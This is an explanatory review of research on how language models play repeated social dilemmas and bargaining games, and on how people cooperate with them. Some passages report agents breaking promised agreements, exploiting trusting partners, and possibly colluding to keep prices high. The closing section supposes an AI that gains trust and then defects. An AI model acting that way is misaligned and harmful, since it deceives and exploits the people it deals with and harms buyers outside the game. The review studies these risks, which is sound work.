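Cicero's language model wrote its messages, but a separate planner chose its moves. From 2023, researchers also let language models choose the moves. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The model receives a prompt containing the rules and payoffs, both players' choices in earlier rounds, and a question about which option it chooses. It replies with one letter. The experimenters' software puts the same question to the other player, calculates the payoffs, adds the round to the history and sends both players the updated prompt. Akata and colleagues called the options F and J because words such as "cooperate" might have influenced the choice.

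A language model's parameters don't change during a game, and its only information about its partner comes from the prompt. S++, by contrast, revises its aspiration level as it plays. A language model can start on an unfamiliar game from a paragraph of rules, whereas the neural networks in Gathering or the Coin Game needed long training on the game itself. But nobody designed the language model for such games. It has no maximin strategy to fall back on and no rule for how long to punish a defection. Its way of playing is a by-product of the text it learned from and its developer's later training, so researchers have to discover it by watching the model play.

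Researchers can also have the model write a complete strategy before the game, much as Axelrod's entrants did. The model describes the strategy in words, and the researchers turn it into an ordinary program. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) used this method with four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

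### GPT-4 and a single defection

Akata and colleagues had five models play all 144 kinds of two-player, two-action game for ten rounds each. They divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had played for its benefit. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest average score, 0.85. It scored 0.99 in games where both players want the same outcome and 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma and its relatives, but only 0.80 in games where the players must agree on one option and each prefers a different one.

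This measure rewards exploitation. In the prisoner's dilemma that the researchers examined most closely, two cooperators get 8 points each, two defectors get 5 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets nothing. A player who always cooperates with a cooperator therefore scores 0.8, and one who always defects against a cooperator scores 1.

The researchers paired GPT-4 with a program that defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and then defected in every later one. The table compares the players' totals with what they would have earned if GPT-4 had kept cooperating.

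| GPT-4's play after round 1 | GPT-4's total | Partner's total |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects (what it did) | 90 | 10 |
| Always cooperates | 72 | 82 |

By continuing to defect, GPT-4 scored 18 more points than it would have by returning to cooperation, and its partner scored 72 fewer. This was GPT-4's best reply, because the partner never retaliates. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which gives the highest possible total of 95.

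However, GPT-4 does not seem to have planned ahead in the way this suggests. It played no differently in the last round, and it did not respond when the researchers varied the chance of another round. Its behaviour looks more like the harshest trigger strategy, applied whether or not it fits the game. New labels, new cover stories and most changes of currency made little difference. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. The 2023 version of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* reports that it did so from round 3. The same information makes people more forgiving. Generous tit for tat forgives without this information because its designers built forgiveness into it.

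Tournament scores can also be misleading. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament with 240 classical strategies and report that the models did at least as well as the best of the strategies. Their evidence is mainly the number of games the models won and their lead in points. Tit for tat would do poorly on these measures because it never outscores its partner in a game.

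### Knowing the pattern and ignoring it

GPT-4 itself lost points in the Battle of the Sexes because it had difficulty taking turns. In this game, a couple choose between football and ballet, and they get nothing if they go to different places. If both go to football, one gets 10 points and the other 7. If both go to the ballet, the payoffs are reversed. People often settle on taking turns, which gives each an average of 8.5 points per round.

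GPT-4 played this game with a program that alternated between the two options, beginning with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time, so the two players made the same choice in only half the rounds. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner 35. Each would have earned 85 if GPT-4 had followed the alternation. S++ would have had this alternation among its experts from the start.

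When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it was right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 if it was only watching two other players. But it did not use the prediction when it chose its own move. The researchers therefore changed the prompt so that GPT-4 had to predict the partner's move before choosing, a method they call social chain-of-thought. With this prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5.

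### Newer models, from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The repeated prisoner's dilemma had ten rounds and the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt included the full history of play. The models performed similarly in tests of coordination and strategic reasoning but differed in how often they cooperated.

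| Model | Developer | Cooperation overall | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 71.5% | 99% or more | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 56.2% | 86.9% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5% | under 2.7% | under 2.7% |

Unlike GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.6 tends to keep cooperating after its partner defects. In one example, the partner cooperated for four rounds and then defected in two, and Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in round 7. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games until the ninth round and then always defected in the tenth and last, when its partner could no longer respond. In comparable experiments, 10 to 20 per cent of people still cooperate in the last round.

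Affonso suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, or may simply fail to reason backwards from the last round. Either way, a partner who knows the model's habit can cooperate for nine rounds, defect in the tenth and collect 5 points instead of 3 in more than half of the games.

A model's successor may not play the same way. Affonso reports that cooperation rose from 8.3 per cent in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50.3 per cent in OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano. The OpenAI comparison covers only small models. The larger and newer GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, so part of the decline may reflect a model's size rather than its generation.

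Recent models cooperate much less when they meet only once. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas. One was a public goods game in which three players each have 1 point to keep or contribute. The experimenters multiply the contributions by 1.5 and divide the total equally among the players. If all contribute, each ends with 1.5 points, but every point contributed returns only half a point to the contributor. The newer models nearly always defected in single rounds of these dilemmas. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and it still kept its point in about 80 per cent of the public goods games.

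Part of the difference from Affonso's results comes from repetition, which gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate. The instructions probably matter too. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own points, whereas the prompt Affonso prints states the rules and asks for a choice. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in a final round, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would not cooperate in a game with only one round.

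### Cooperating too readily

Not all early models were as unforgiving as GPT-4. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) found that three models of that period were, overall, more cooperative than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people over 100 rounds and found that some were still more cooperative.

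| | Same partner throughout | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28% | 50% |

People cooperated half as much when they could not build a relationship. Several models' cooperation rates stayed above 80 per cent, and two models cooperated more with changing partners than with a fixed one. However, the changing partners existed only in the prompt, where the researchers told the model that its opponent would change. They then paired it with an agent that had no memory.

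Cooperating often did not hurt these models. Qwen earned 300 points, the total for mutual cooperation in every round, while people with changing partners averaged 157. A model that always cooperated would have earned nothing against an opponent that always defected, but the study had no such opponent.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) did include exploitative opponents. Five open models played 30 rounds against the four programs that Hilbe and colleagues had used with people, two extortionate and two generous. The extortionate programs never cooperate right after their partner defects, whereas the strongly generous program still cooperates 18 or 36 per cent of the time, depending on its own last move.

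Jung and colleagues use two measures. The first is a model's rate of cooperation with the generous programs minus its rate with the extortionate ones. A model that cooperates in 90 per cent of rounds with generous partners and 40 per cent with extortionate ones scores +0.50. The second compares how often the model cooperates after a round of mutual cooperation with how often it does so after a round in which its partner exploited it. Both are needed, because a model can react to a betrayal without recognising what kind of partner it has. The human figure in the table comes from Hilbe and colleagues' experiment.

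| Player | Generous minus extortionate | After mutual cooperation minus after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| People (2014) | +0.34 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo 3 (7B) | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.28 |

Qwen, DeepSeek and Olmo are reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Gemma and Llama are ordinary chat models. Llama cooperated more with extortioners than with generous partners, and more after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance.

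Llama may not have played badly, because constant cooperation earns the most against all four of these fixed programs. The reasoning models mostly ended near mutual defection with the extortioners, earning about 1 point a round, while a constant cooperator would have earned 1.91 against the strong extortioner. So a high score means a model resists extortion as people do, which protects other players more than it helps the model.

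### Too much memory

Experimenters choose how many past rounds a model sees. Tewolde and colleagues showed their models the last three rounds, *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used the last ten, and Affonso showed all of them. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this choice can determine whether cooperation lasts. They had copies of the same model play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 per cent chance of another round each time, and varied the visible history from 0 to 80 rounds. The table gives cooperation rates for three of their seven models (two open models from OpenAI and one from Meta).

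| Rounds visible | GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | Llama-3.3-70B, public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 42% | 0% | 3% |
| 2 | 92% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 36% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 23% | 100% | 23% | 100% |
| 80 | 21% | 100% | 4% | 100% |

Without any history, a player cannot reward or punish earlier moves, and cooperation was low in most settings. Two visible rounds are enough for a strategy like tit for tat. Extending the history beyond two rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the other ten, cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or more.

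Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the record of past rounds in the prompt. The models' replies are partly random, so a model sometimes defects and its partner retaliates. If the prompt shows only the last two rounds, both defections drop out of it once the players have cooperated twice, which has much the same effect as forgiveness. With 80 rounds shown, the defections stay in the prompt long afterwards and make each later reply more likely to be a defection.

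To check that the content of the record, not its length, had reduced cooperation, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the last two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models. They also paired agents that saw 2 rounds with agents that saw 80. The agents that saw 80 cooperated less than their partners, by 28 percentage points in one model.

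Some models kept cooperating even though up to 90 per cent of their written reasoning mentioned a defection. That reasoning also discussed the long run more. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of such forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50 to nearly 100 per cent in that game and from 35 to 100 per cent in a trust game it had not been trained on.

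This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because 98 per cent of the training examples ended in cooperation. The model may have learned mainly to cooperate, whatever the reasoning. It also played only with copies of itself in these tests, so nobody knows whether it would still defend itself against a partner that defects on purpose.

### Reasoning about one round or about the whole game

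Explicit reasoning can reduce cooperation. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when Liu and colleagues asked it only for a decision, but cooperation fell to 6.9 per cent when it had to write out its reasons first. This result is not typical, as reasoning hurt that model more in this game than in any other. According to Tewolde and colleagues, two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, had already found that reasoning models cooperate less, for example by free-riding in public goods games.

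Jung and colleagues print some of the reasoning behind such defections. In round 3 against one of the fixed programs, Qwen3-8B assigns a probability *p* to its partner cooperating. Cooperating then earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, which is always more, so it defects. The same calculation leads the simplest Q-learners to mutual defection, and it ignores how the model's own moves might change *p* later.

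Jung and colleagues corrected much of this by adding one sentence reminding the model that the choice with the highest immediate payoff might not give the highest total over the game. Qwen3-8B's score for telling generous from extortionate partners rose from +0.53 to +0.80, because it now kept cooperating with the generous programs while still refusing the extortioners. The same sentence hardly changed Llama's behaviour.

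Evidence from newer models also suggests that reasoning does not in itself cause defection. Tewolde and colleagues found that models almost always defected in single rounds, with or without reasoning. The cleanest comparison comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which they tested both with and without it. In repeated games, the model's average payoff with reasoning was 63 per cent of the way from the payoff for universal defection to that for universal cooperation. Without reasoning, it was 65 per cent. The average across all six models was 59 per cent.

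When partners changed, that average fell to between 23 and 32 per cent, although the models could look up what each new partner had done before. They failed to reward a good reputation, cooperating less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. Recent models, like people but unlike the small models in Gao and Raffo's study, cooperate less when partners change.

### Agents that deal for an owner

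As Affonso notes, Perplexity already offers an assistant that makes purchases for its users, and markets are emerging in which agents negotiate on both sides. In such markets, an agent that gives in too easily costs its owner money. In the Nash demand game, two players each claim a share of a sum and get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. Anthropic's models claimed 32 to 41 per cent on average, which avoids breakdowns but lets an opponent take the larger share. OpenAI's newest models claimed more, and also offered less when they could propose a split that the other side had to accept or refuse.

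In bargaining, the models' average claims ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the sum and did not depend on how cooperative a model was in other games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents claiming the lowest and highest of these averages would leave 17 per cent unclaimed.

Tewolde and colleagues tested bargaining in which agents write binding contracts before they play. Each agent proposed a contract, the agents voted, and they played under the winning proposal. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. If the players agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 2 points, a lone defector keeps 1 and the cooperator gets 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The next table shows average payoffs over all four dilemmas,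 scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Model | Repeated games | Games with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.65 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.63 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.45 |

With contracts, the models averaged 0.80 in a single round, the best result of any arrangement the researchers tried, compared with 0.07 in a single round without contracts and 0.59 in repeated games. But the gains were unequal. Both versions of Gemini 3 Flash averaged more than 1, while GPT-4o, the oldest model, came last. Full cooperation gives the highest total in each of these dilemmas, and contracts only move points between players, so a model that averages more than 1 must be receiving points that others could have had.

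More capable models did not always earn more. With contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned less than the much cheaper Qwen3-30B, and slightly less than it did in repeated games. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice when contracts are available. Its results varied widely, so its exact rank means little, but it is a capable model that lost points to less accommodating ones.

GPT-4o lost for a different reason. In some games it recognised which action was best but still chose at random in order to "stay unpredictable". Choosing at random makes sense in matching pennies, where a predictable player loses, but not in a game where the partner needs to know what to expect. GPT-4o's payoff was even lower, at 0.24, when the agents could hand their decisions to a neutral mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance. All the newer models earned at least 0.58 with the mediator.

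Such losses might not last if owners replaced low-earning agents with higher-earning ones. In a simulation of this process, the population became almost fully cooperative with contracts, mediation or repeated games. Without any of these arrangements, replacement drove out the more cooperative agents and left everyone worse off. The simulation assumes that owners can see how well each agent does, which is harder when they never learn what a better negotiator would have got.

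Cooperation between agents can also harm people who are not in the game. For two competing sellers, keeping prices high is the cooperative choice in a prisoner's dilemma, and undercutting is the defection. Buyers pay the higher prices, but they are not players, so the payoff table omits their loss, and a lasting cartel would count as complete cooperation under the Nash bargaining solution. Affonso points to earlier research in which pricing programs based on Q-learning learned to collude without being programmed to. The remedies that worked in the experiments above, such as a reminder to consider the total over the game or a binding contract, could also make collusion between sellers' agents more stable. An agent that sets prices for a shop has to cooperate with customers and compete with rival shops, so a general inclination to cooperate is not enough.

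## 2025 and 2026: people play with language models

The machines in the disclosure and exploitation experiments of 2019 and 2021 could not talk, and S# had only a fixed list of phrases. A language model can propose a deal, answer objections and make promises in its own words. Researchers have begun to test whether the machine penalty persists when people know they are playing with a language model.

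### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) studied a language model that makes decisions but does not talk to the other player. They recruited 2,905 people online, a sample fairly typical of Britain in age, gender and education. Participants played five games without exchanging messages or learning any results along the way. In some decisions, an early version of ChatGPT replaced the partner. The partner still received the money, so anyone who took advantage of ChatGPT was taking money from a person.

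The researchers used three arrangements. In the first, chance determined whether ChatGPT took over a player's decision. In the second, that player chose whether to hand it over. In both, the other player made two decisions, one in case a human had decided and one in case ChatGPT had. In the third, players could also hand over their decisions, but the other player made only one decision, without knowing whether a human or ChatGPT had decided.

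The table shows how people behaved in the two arrangements where they could tell a human from ChatGPT. In the trust game, the first mover could send 2 units, which the experimenters tripled to 6, and the second mover could return any part of the 6. In the ultimatum game, one player proposed how to divide 10 units and the other accepted or rejected the proposal. In the coordination game, both players gained if they picked the same word out of five.

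| Decision | Human partner | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, sent the money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game, average returned | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag Hunt, cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game, picked the most popular word | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game, average offer | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game, lowest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All these differences are statistically significant, though several are small. In the trust game, first movers trusted ChatGPT less than they trusted humans, while second movers returned almost as much to ChatGPT as to humans. This pattern is the reverse of what Karpus and colleagues found in 2021. The milder exploitation fits von Schenk and colleagues' finding that people are more generous to a machine when a human receives its earnings.

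The Stag Hunt results also suggest distrust. Players got 8 units each if both cooperated and 4 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 1. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns an average of 8*p* + (1 − *p*) and defecting earns 5*p* + 4(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better when *p* is above one half. People who defected against ChatGPT therefore presumably doubted that it would cooperate. It always did, so each of them got 5 units instead of 8.

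In one arrangement, ChatGPT took over a player's decision by chance, and in another, the player chose to hand it over. The researchers compared the two to see whether people resented partners who chose to do so. They found no clear sign of resentment. People were about equally generous in both cases, and on average they considered handing over a decision acceptable.

When people could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT had made a decision, they behaved as they did towards humans, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT. Players did hand over many of their decisions, 41 per cent when this was secret and 38 per cent when it was visible. Dvorak and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, need to come with measures that build trust, such as independent testing.

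The design may exaggerate the penalty somewhat. Participants answered the human and ChatGPT versions of the same question side by side, which could have suggested that their answers should differ. They also had no chance to find out how ChatGPT behaved, so the experiment measures what people expect of a language model, and feel they owe it, before they have played the game with it.

### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

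In *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (2024), Wang, Song and colleagues let people talk to the model and see what it did. They published the final version in 2026 as *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. The participants were 1,152 students at universities in three Chinese cities, in eight groups of 144. In four of the groups, the researchers told participants truthfully whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines".

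Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner every time. Two cooperators got 70 points each, and two defectors got 40 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10. Before choosing, each player sent two messages in their own words. Because partners never met again, nobody could punish a defector later or earn a reputation with the next partner.

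All the machine partners ran on GPT-4 and had the same instructions, except for one paragraph describing a character. The cooperative agent was to play a person who wants a high payoff for both sides and helps the partner. The selfish agent was to care only about its own payoff. The fair agent was to put its own interests first and seek a high payoff for itself, but also to care about fairness and its partner's payoff and feelings. Before each choice, the instructions had the model consider the consequences of both options, the results of earlier rounds, and whether to trust this partner's messages. They did not include any directions to cooperate, or to keep or break a promise.

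The next table shows how far each cooperation rate is from the rate in human pairs, in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals differ from each other.

 The figures marked "about" follow from the effect sizes that the study reports.

| Partner | Pairs that agreed to cooperate | Agreements the agent broke | People's cooperation relative to human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 80% | – | – |
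| Fair agent | 87.5% | about 10% | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Cooperative agent | about 81% | almost none | −0.52 |
| Selfish agent | about 80% | about 72% | −0.97 |

People cooperated as much with the fair agents as with humans. They cooperated less with the selfish agents and also with the cooperative ones, even though the cooperative agents kept almost every promise.

Self-interest cannot explain why people treated the fair agents better. After an agreement with a cooperative agent, a person earns 80 points by defecting and 70 by cooperating, so defecting gains 10 points. A fair agent breaks about one agreement in ten, so defecting earns an average of 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76 points and cooperating earns 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 10 = 64. People therefore had slightly more to gain by defecting against a fair agent, at 12 points.

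The study explains these results through norms, meaning what people believe others in their position do. After the game, participants guessed how often the other participants had cooperated, and earned a bonus if they were right. Their guesses were highest in the group with fair agents. The group with cooperative agents was split between people who expected most participants to return the kindness and people who expected most to exploit it. These guesses predicted participants' own cooperation better than anything else in the survey.

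People also rated the cooperative agents as likeable and trustworthy but less intelligent than humans. With machine partners, perceived intelligence predicted cooperation, but perceived trustworthiness did not. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* suggests that a fair agent resembles a typical human cooperator, who is willing to cooperate but stops when others do not. A partner that cooperates whatever others do may instead seem to be just following its programming, as Karpus and colleagues had suggested.

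This explanation is plausible but unproven, and the study describes its findings as correlational. Participants' own cooperation may have led them to guess that others cooperated too. Across all the agents, people cooperated most with those that broke a few promises, but this does not mean that breaking promises helps. The one-paragraph description changed both what the agents said and what they did, so their messages could explain the difference.

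Part of the machine penalty also remained. People broke their agreements with fair agents more often than their agreements with humans, but they reached more agreements with fair agents, so total cooperation was about equal. With 144 people in each group, the result is compatible with a true gap of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

The researchers told the other four groups only that partners might be humans or machines. Fair agents again matched humans. The shortfall for cooperative agents shrank from 0.52 to 0.19 standard deviations, which suggests people exploit unconditional kindness more readily when they are certain it comes from a machine.

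### One conversation with GPT-5.2

Unlike these two experiments, *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) let people build a relationship with one partner. Its 234 participants, at two British universities, each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After every round, a game continued with probability 0.8, so games lasted five rounds on average. The partner was either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and participants were told truthfully which. GPT-5.2 started each game with no memory of earlier ones.

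Two cooperators got 30 points each and two defectors 17, while a lone defector got 37 and the cooperator nothing. With the harshest trigger strategy, cooperation pays if the chance of another round is at least

(37 − 30) / (37 − 17) = 7 / 20 = 0.35.

The game's continuation probability of 0.8 is well above this threshold. Cooperating throughout earns an expected 150 points (30 / 0.2), while defecting from the start earns 105 (37 + 0.8 × 17 / 0.2).

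The table shows how often people cooperated.

| Partner and messages | People | All rounds | First rounds | Last three games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no messages | 54 | 49% | 58% | 55% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 72 | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 89% | 83% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 83% | 80% |

A single conversation produced almost the entire effect. Further conversations raised cooperation by less than one percentage point, probably because little was left to settle. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in about 90% or more of games, whether or not it could talk, and usually did what it said it would. In an earlier experiment between people with the same basic payoffs, chatting before every round added another 11 points, but in that experiment chance sometimes changed the players' actions, which gave them more to discuss.

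People cooperated 8.4 points more with the AI than with other people. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051) and shrank to 3 points in the last three games. The experiment therefore found no sign of a machine penalty when people can talk, but it does not firmly establish a preference for the machine.

The comparison with human partners is imperfect because those sessions took place at a different university from the AI chat sessions, and human pairs had 40 seconds to chat instead of 120. The sessions without messages also took place at that other university, though a difference between student groups could hardly explain a gap of 35 points. There were no human pairs without messages, so the study cannot show whether people would have cooperated less with a silent AI than with a silent human.

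### Who broke the deal, and who made the threats

When cooperation with the AI broke down, the human had nearly always defected first.

| Messages with the AI | Games in which cooperation broke down | Human defected first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 99.6% |
| One chat before each game | 26.8% | 81.5% |
| Chat before every round | 31.7% | 95.0% |

Without messages, people often defected on a partner that had opened by cooperating. Defecting didn't benefit them, because GPT-5.2 retaliated for 2.4 rounds on average and often until the end of the game. GPT-4 had retaliated similarly against other programs. Some people may have defected to exploit the AI, and others because they expected it to defect. The researchers did not ask participants what they expected, so they cannot separate greed from fear as Karpus and colleagues did.

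Anwar and Georgalos report that players kept 94 to 98 per cent of their conditional promises to cooperate but carried out only 50 per cent of their threats to punish, in 108 cases where the partner had defected. These figures combine the humans and the AI, although the paper presents them as a finding about the participants. The AI made nearly all the threats. When the players could chat before every round, 64.1 per cent of the AI's contributions contained a threat, compared with 1.6 per cent of the humans'. The 50 per cent therefore mostly reflects the behaviour of GPT-5.2, which often threatened to retaliate and then let the defection pass. The AI also made most of the conditional promises. In the same sessions, people stated a rule for their own play only 26 times and followed it in the next round 22 times.

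People talked to each other differently. A typical remark was two words long, and nobody mentioned punishment. They had less time, but they also may not have needed to state a rule that both sides took for granted.

### Did people stop reciprocating?

The researchers estimated which strategies people used by finding the mixture of six strategies that would make the observed choices most likely, allowing for occasional errors. The table compares the two groups that could chat before every round.

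| Strategy | With the AI | With a human |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 40% | 15% |
| Tit for tat | 0% | 40% |
| Defect for ever after one defection | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 21% | 8% |
| Punish for two rounds | 21% | 5% |
| Always defect | 6% | 5% |

Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people reciprocate with humans but cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The drop in tit for tat is clear, but the rise in unconditional cooperation could be due to chance (*p* = 0.062). Even by these estimates, more than half of the people who played with the AI used strategies that respond to defection.

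A bigger problem is that most of the strategies predict the same moves until somebody defects. If two players cooperate for five rounds, nobody can tell whether they would have retaliated. Only 16 per cent of the rounds with the AI came after a defection in the same game, compared with 28.5 per cent of the rounds with humans. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that their estimates for play with the AI therefore rest on few informative rounds.

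They also report that people who could chat before every round let 68 per cent of the AI's defections go unpunished. But people usually defected first, so many of those defections were probably retaliation. Someone who accepts retaliation and returns to cooperation is repairing the relationship, which is different from trusting a partner that has cheated.

### Why the results differ

In *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models* (Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, 2025), 100 people played 30 rounds against a human, a simple bot and a GPT model. Another 192 played a single round against a human or a language model, half of them after exchanging messages. People cooperated often with the language model, but 10 to 15 percentage points less than with humans. Messages raised the likelihood of cooperation by 88 per cent with both kinds of partner, so the gap remained.

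| Experiment | Messages | Encounters | Cooperation compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dvorak and colleagues | No | Single, with no results shown | 7 points lower in the prisoner's dilemma |
| Niszczota and colleagues | For some players | Single and repeated | 10 to 15 points lower |
| Wang and colleagues, fair agents | Yes | New partner each round | No significant difference |
| Wang and colleagues, cooperative agents | Yes | New partner each round | Lower |
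| Anwar and Georgalos | Yes | Repeated | 8 points higher, then 3 |

Conversation makes people more cooperative with both machines and humans, so it removes the penalty only if it increases cooperation with machines more. Fluent messages alone are not enough, since participants in the Chinese experiment exploited the cooperative agents despite rating their messages even more highly than those of the fair agents.

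Repetition alone does not explain the results either. People cooperate more when they keep the same partner, as Gao and Raffo also found, but the same is true with human partners. Niszczota and colleagues found a gap in a game of 30 rounds, while there was none with the fair agents, even though they never met the same person twice. Both successful experiments gave people experience of how this kind of partner behaved after making a promise, over ten rounds or seven games. In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but participants never saw it do so.

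How the agent behaves matters once people can see it. GPT-5.2 and the fair agents both cooperated most of the time, but not unconditionally. This made exploitation unprofitable in the repeated games but could not do so in the Chinese experiment, where any effect must have come from how people judged the agent. Both experiments therefore support this design, though for somewhat different reasons.

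The participants also differed. Dvorak and colleagues recruited adults with an average age of 40, while the Chinese participants were students with an average age of 20, and Anwar and Georgalos also recruited students. Earlier, Japanese participants had been less inclined than Americans to exploit a machine. Attitudes may also have changed between the early days of ChatGPT and 2026, though Dvorak and colleagues found that people who had used ChatGPT before reacted to it no better than others did.

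The machine penalty still exists for language models in some circumstances. The evidence for it is strongest when people must decide without having seen the model act. Two experiments found no overall penalty when people could talk to the model and then see it keep most of its promises. No experiment in this section varied conversation, repetition and conduct separately with both human and machine partners, so the relative importance of the three remains a matter of judgement.

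### Trusting a partner that keeps its word

Researchers have already observed machines winning people's trust and then abusing it on a small scale. The selfish agents in the Chinese experiment reached agreements about as often as humans did, then broke about seven in ten. When an agent broke an agreement that the person kept, the person got 10 points and the agent got 80. In more than 99 per cent of their messages, all three kinds of agent said they would cooperate, so participants could not have identified the selfish ones from their stated intentions. The selfish agents differed from the fair ones by one paragraph of instructions, which an owner could change at any time without the partner knowing.

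ChatGPT also took advantage of people in the trust game. It often trusted others when it moved first but returned little when it moved second, so the player it represented gained money at the expense of the people who had trusted it. People were therefore partly right to trust ChatGPT less in that game, although their lower trust cost them money in the Stag Hunt.

GPT-5.2 did not exploit its partners in this way. Always cooperating with a partner that never defects first is a sensible strategy, because it earns as much as any other strategy and requires no vigilance. But it would leave people open to exploitation if the partner changed. With the payoffs that Anwar and Georgalos used, an AI that defects once on a cooperator gains 7 points and the person loses 30. If the AI defects every third round and the person never retaliates, the AI averages 32.3 points and the person 20. The person still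 earns more than the 17 points from mutual defection, so they might put up with the defections even after noticing them, like the victims of Press and Dyson's extortioners.

The data only weakly support the inference that people would keep cooperating for long. The participants who appeared to cooperate unconditionally had rarely met a partner that cheated first. Participants who played with the selfish agents did see broken promises, and they cooperated far less than any other group. This suggests that people stop trusting a machine when they can see it break its promises.

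After every round, however, participants saw what each side had chosen and earned. Outside the laboratory, people may not see this, and a long record of good service gives them little reason to check. To measure this risk, researchers could have people play several games with a reliable AI that then begins to defect occasionally. They could count how many rounds pass before people respond, both when the results are visible and when they are partly hidden.
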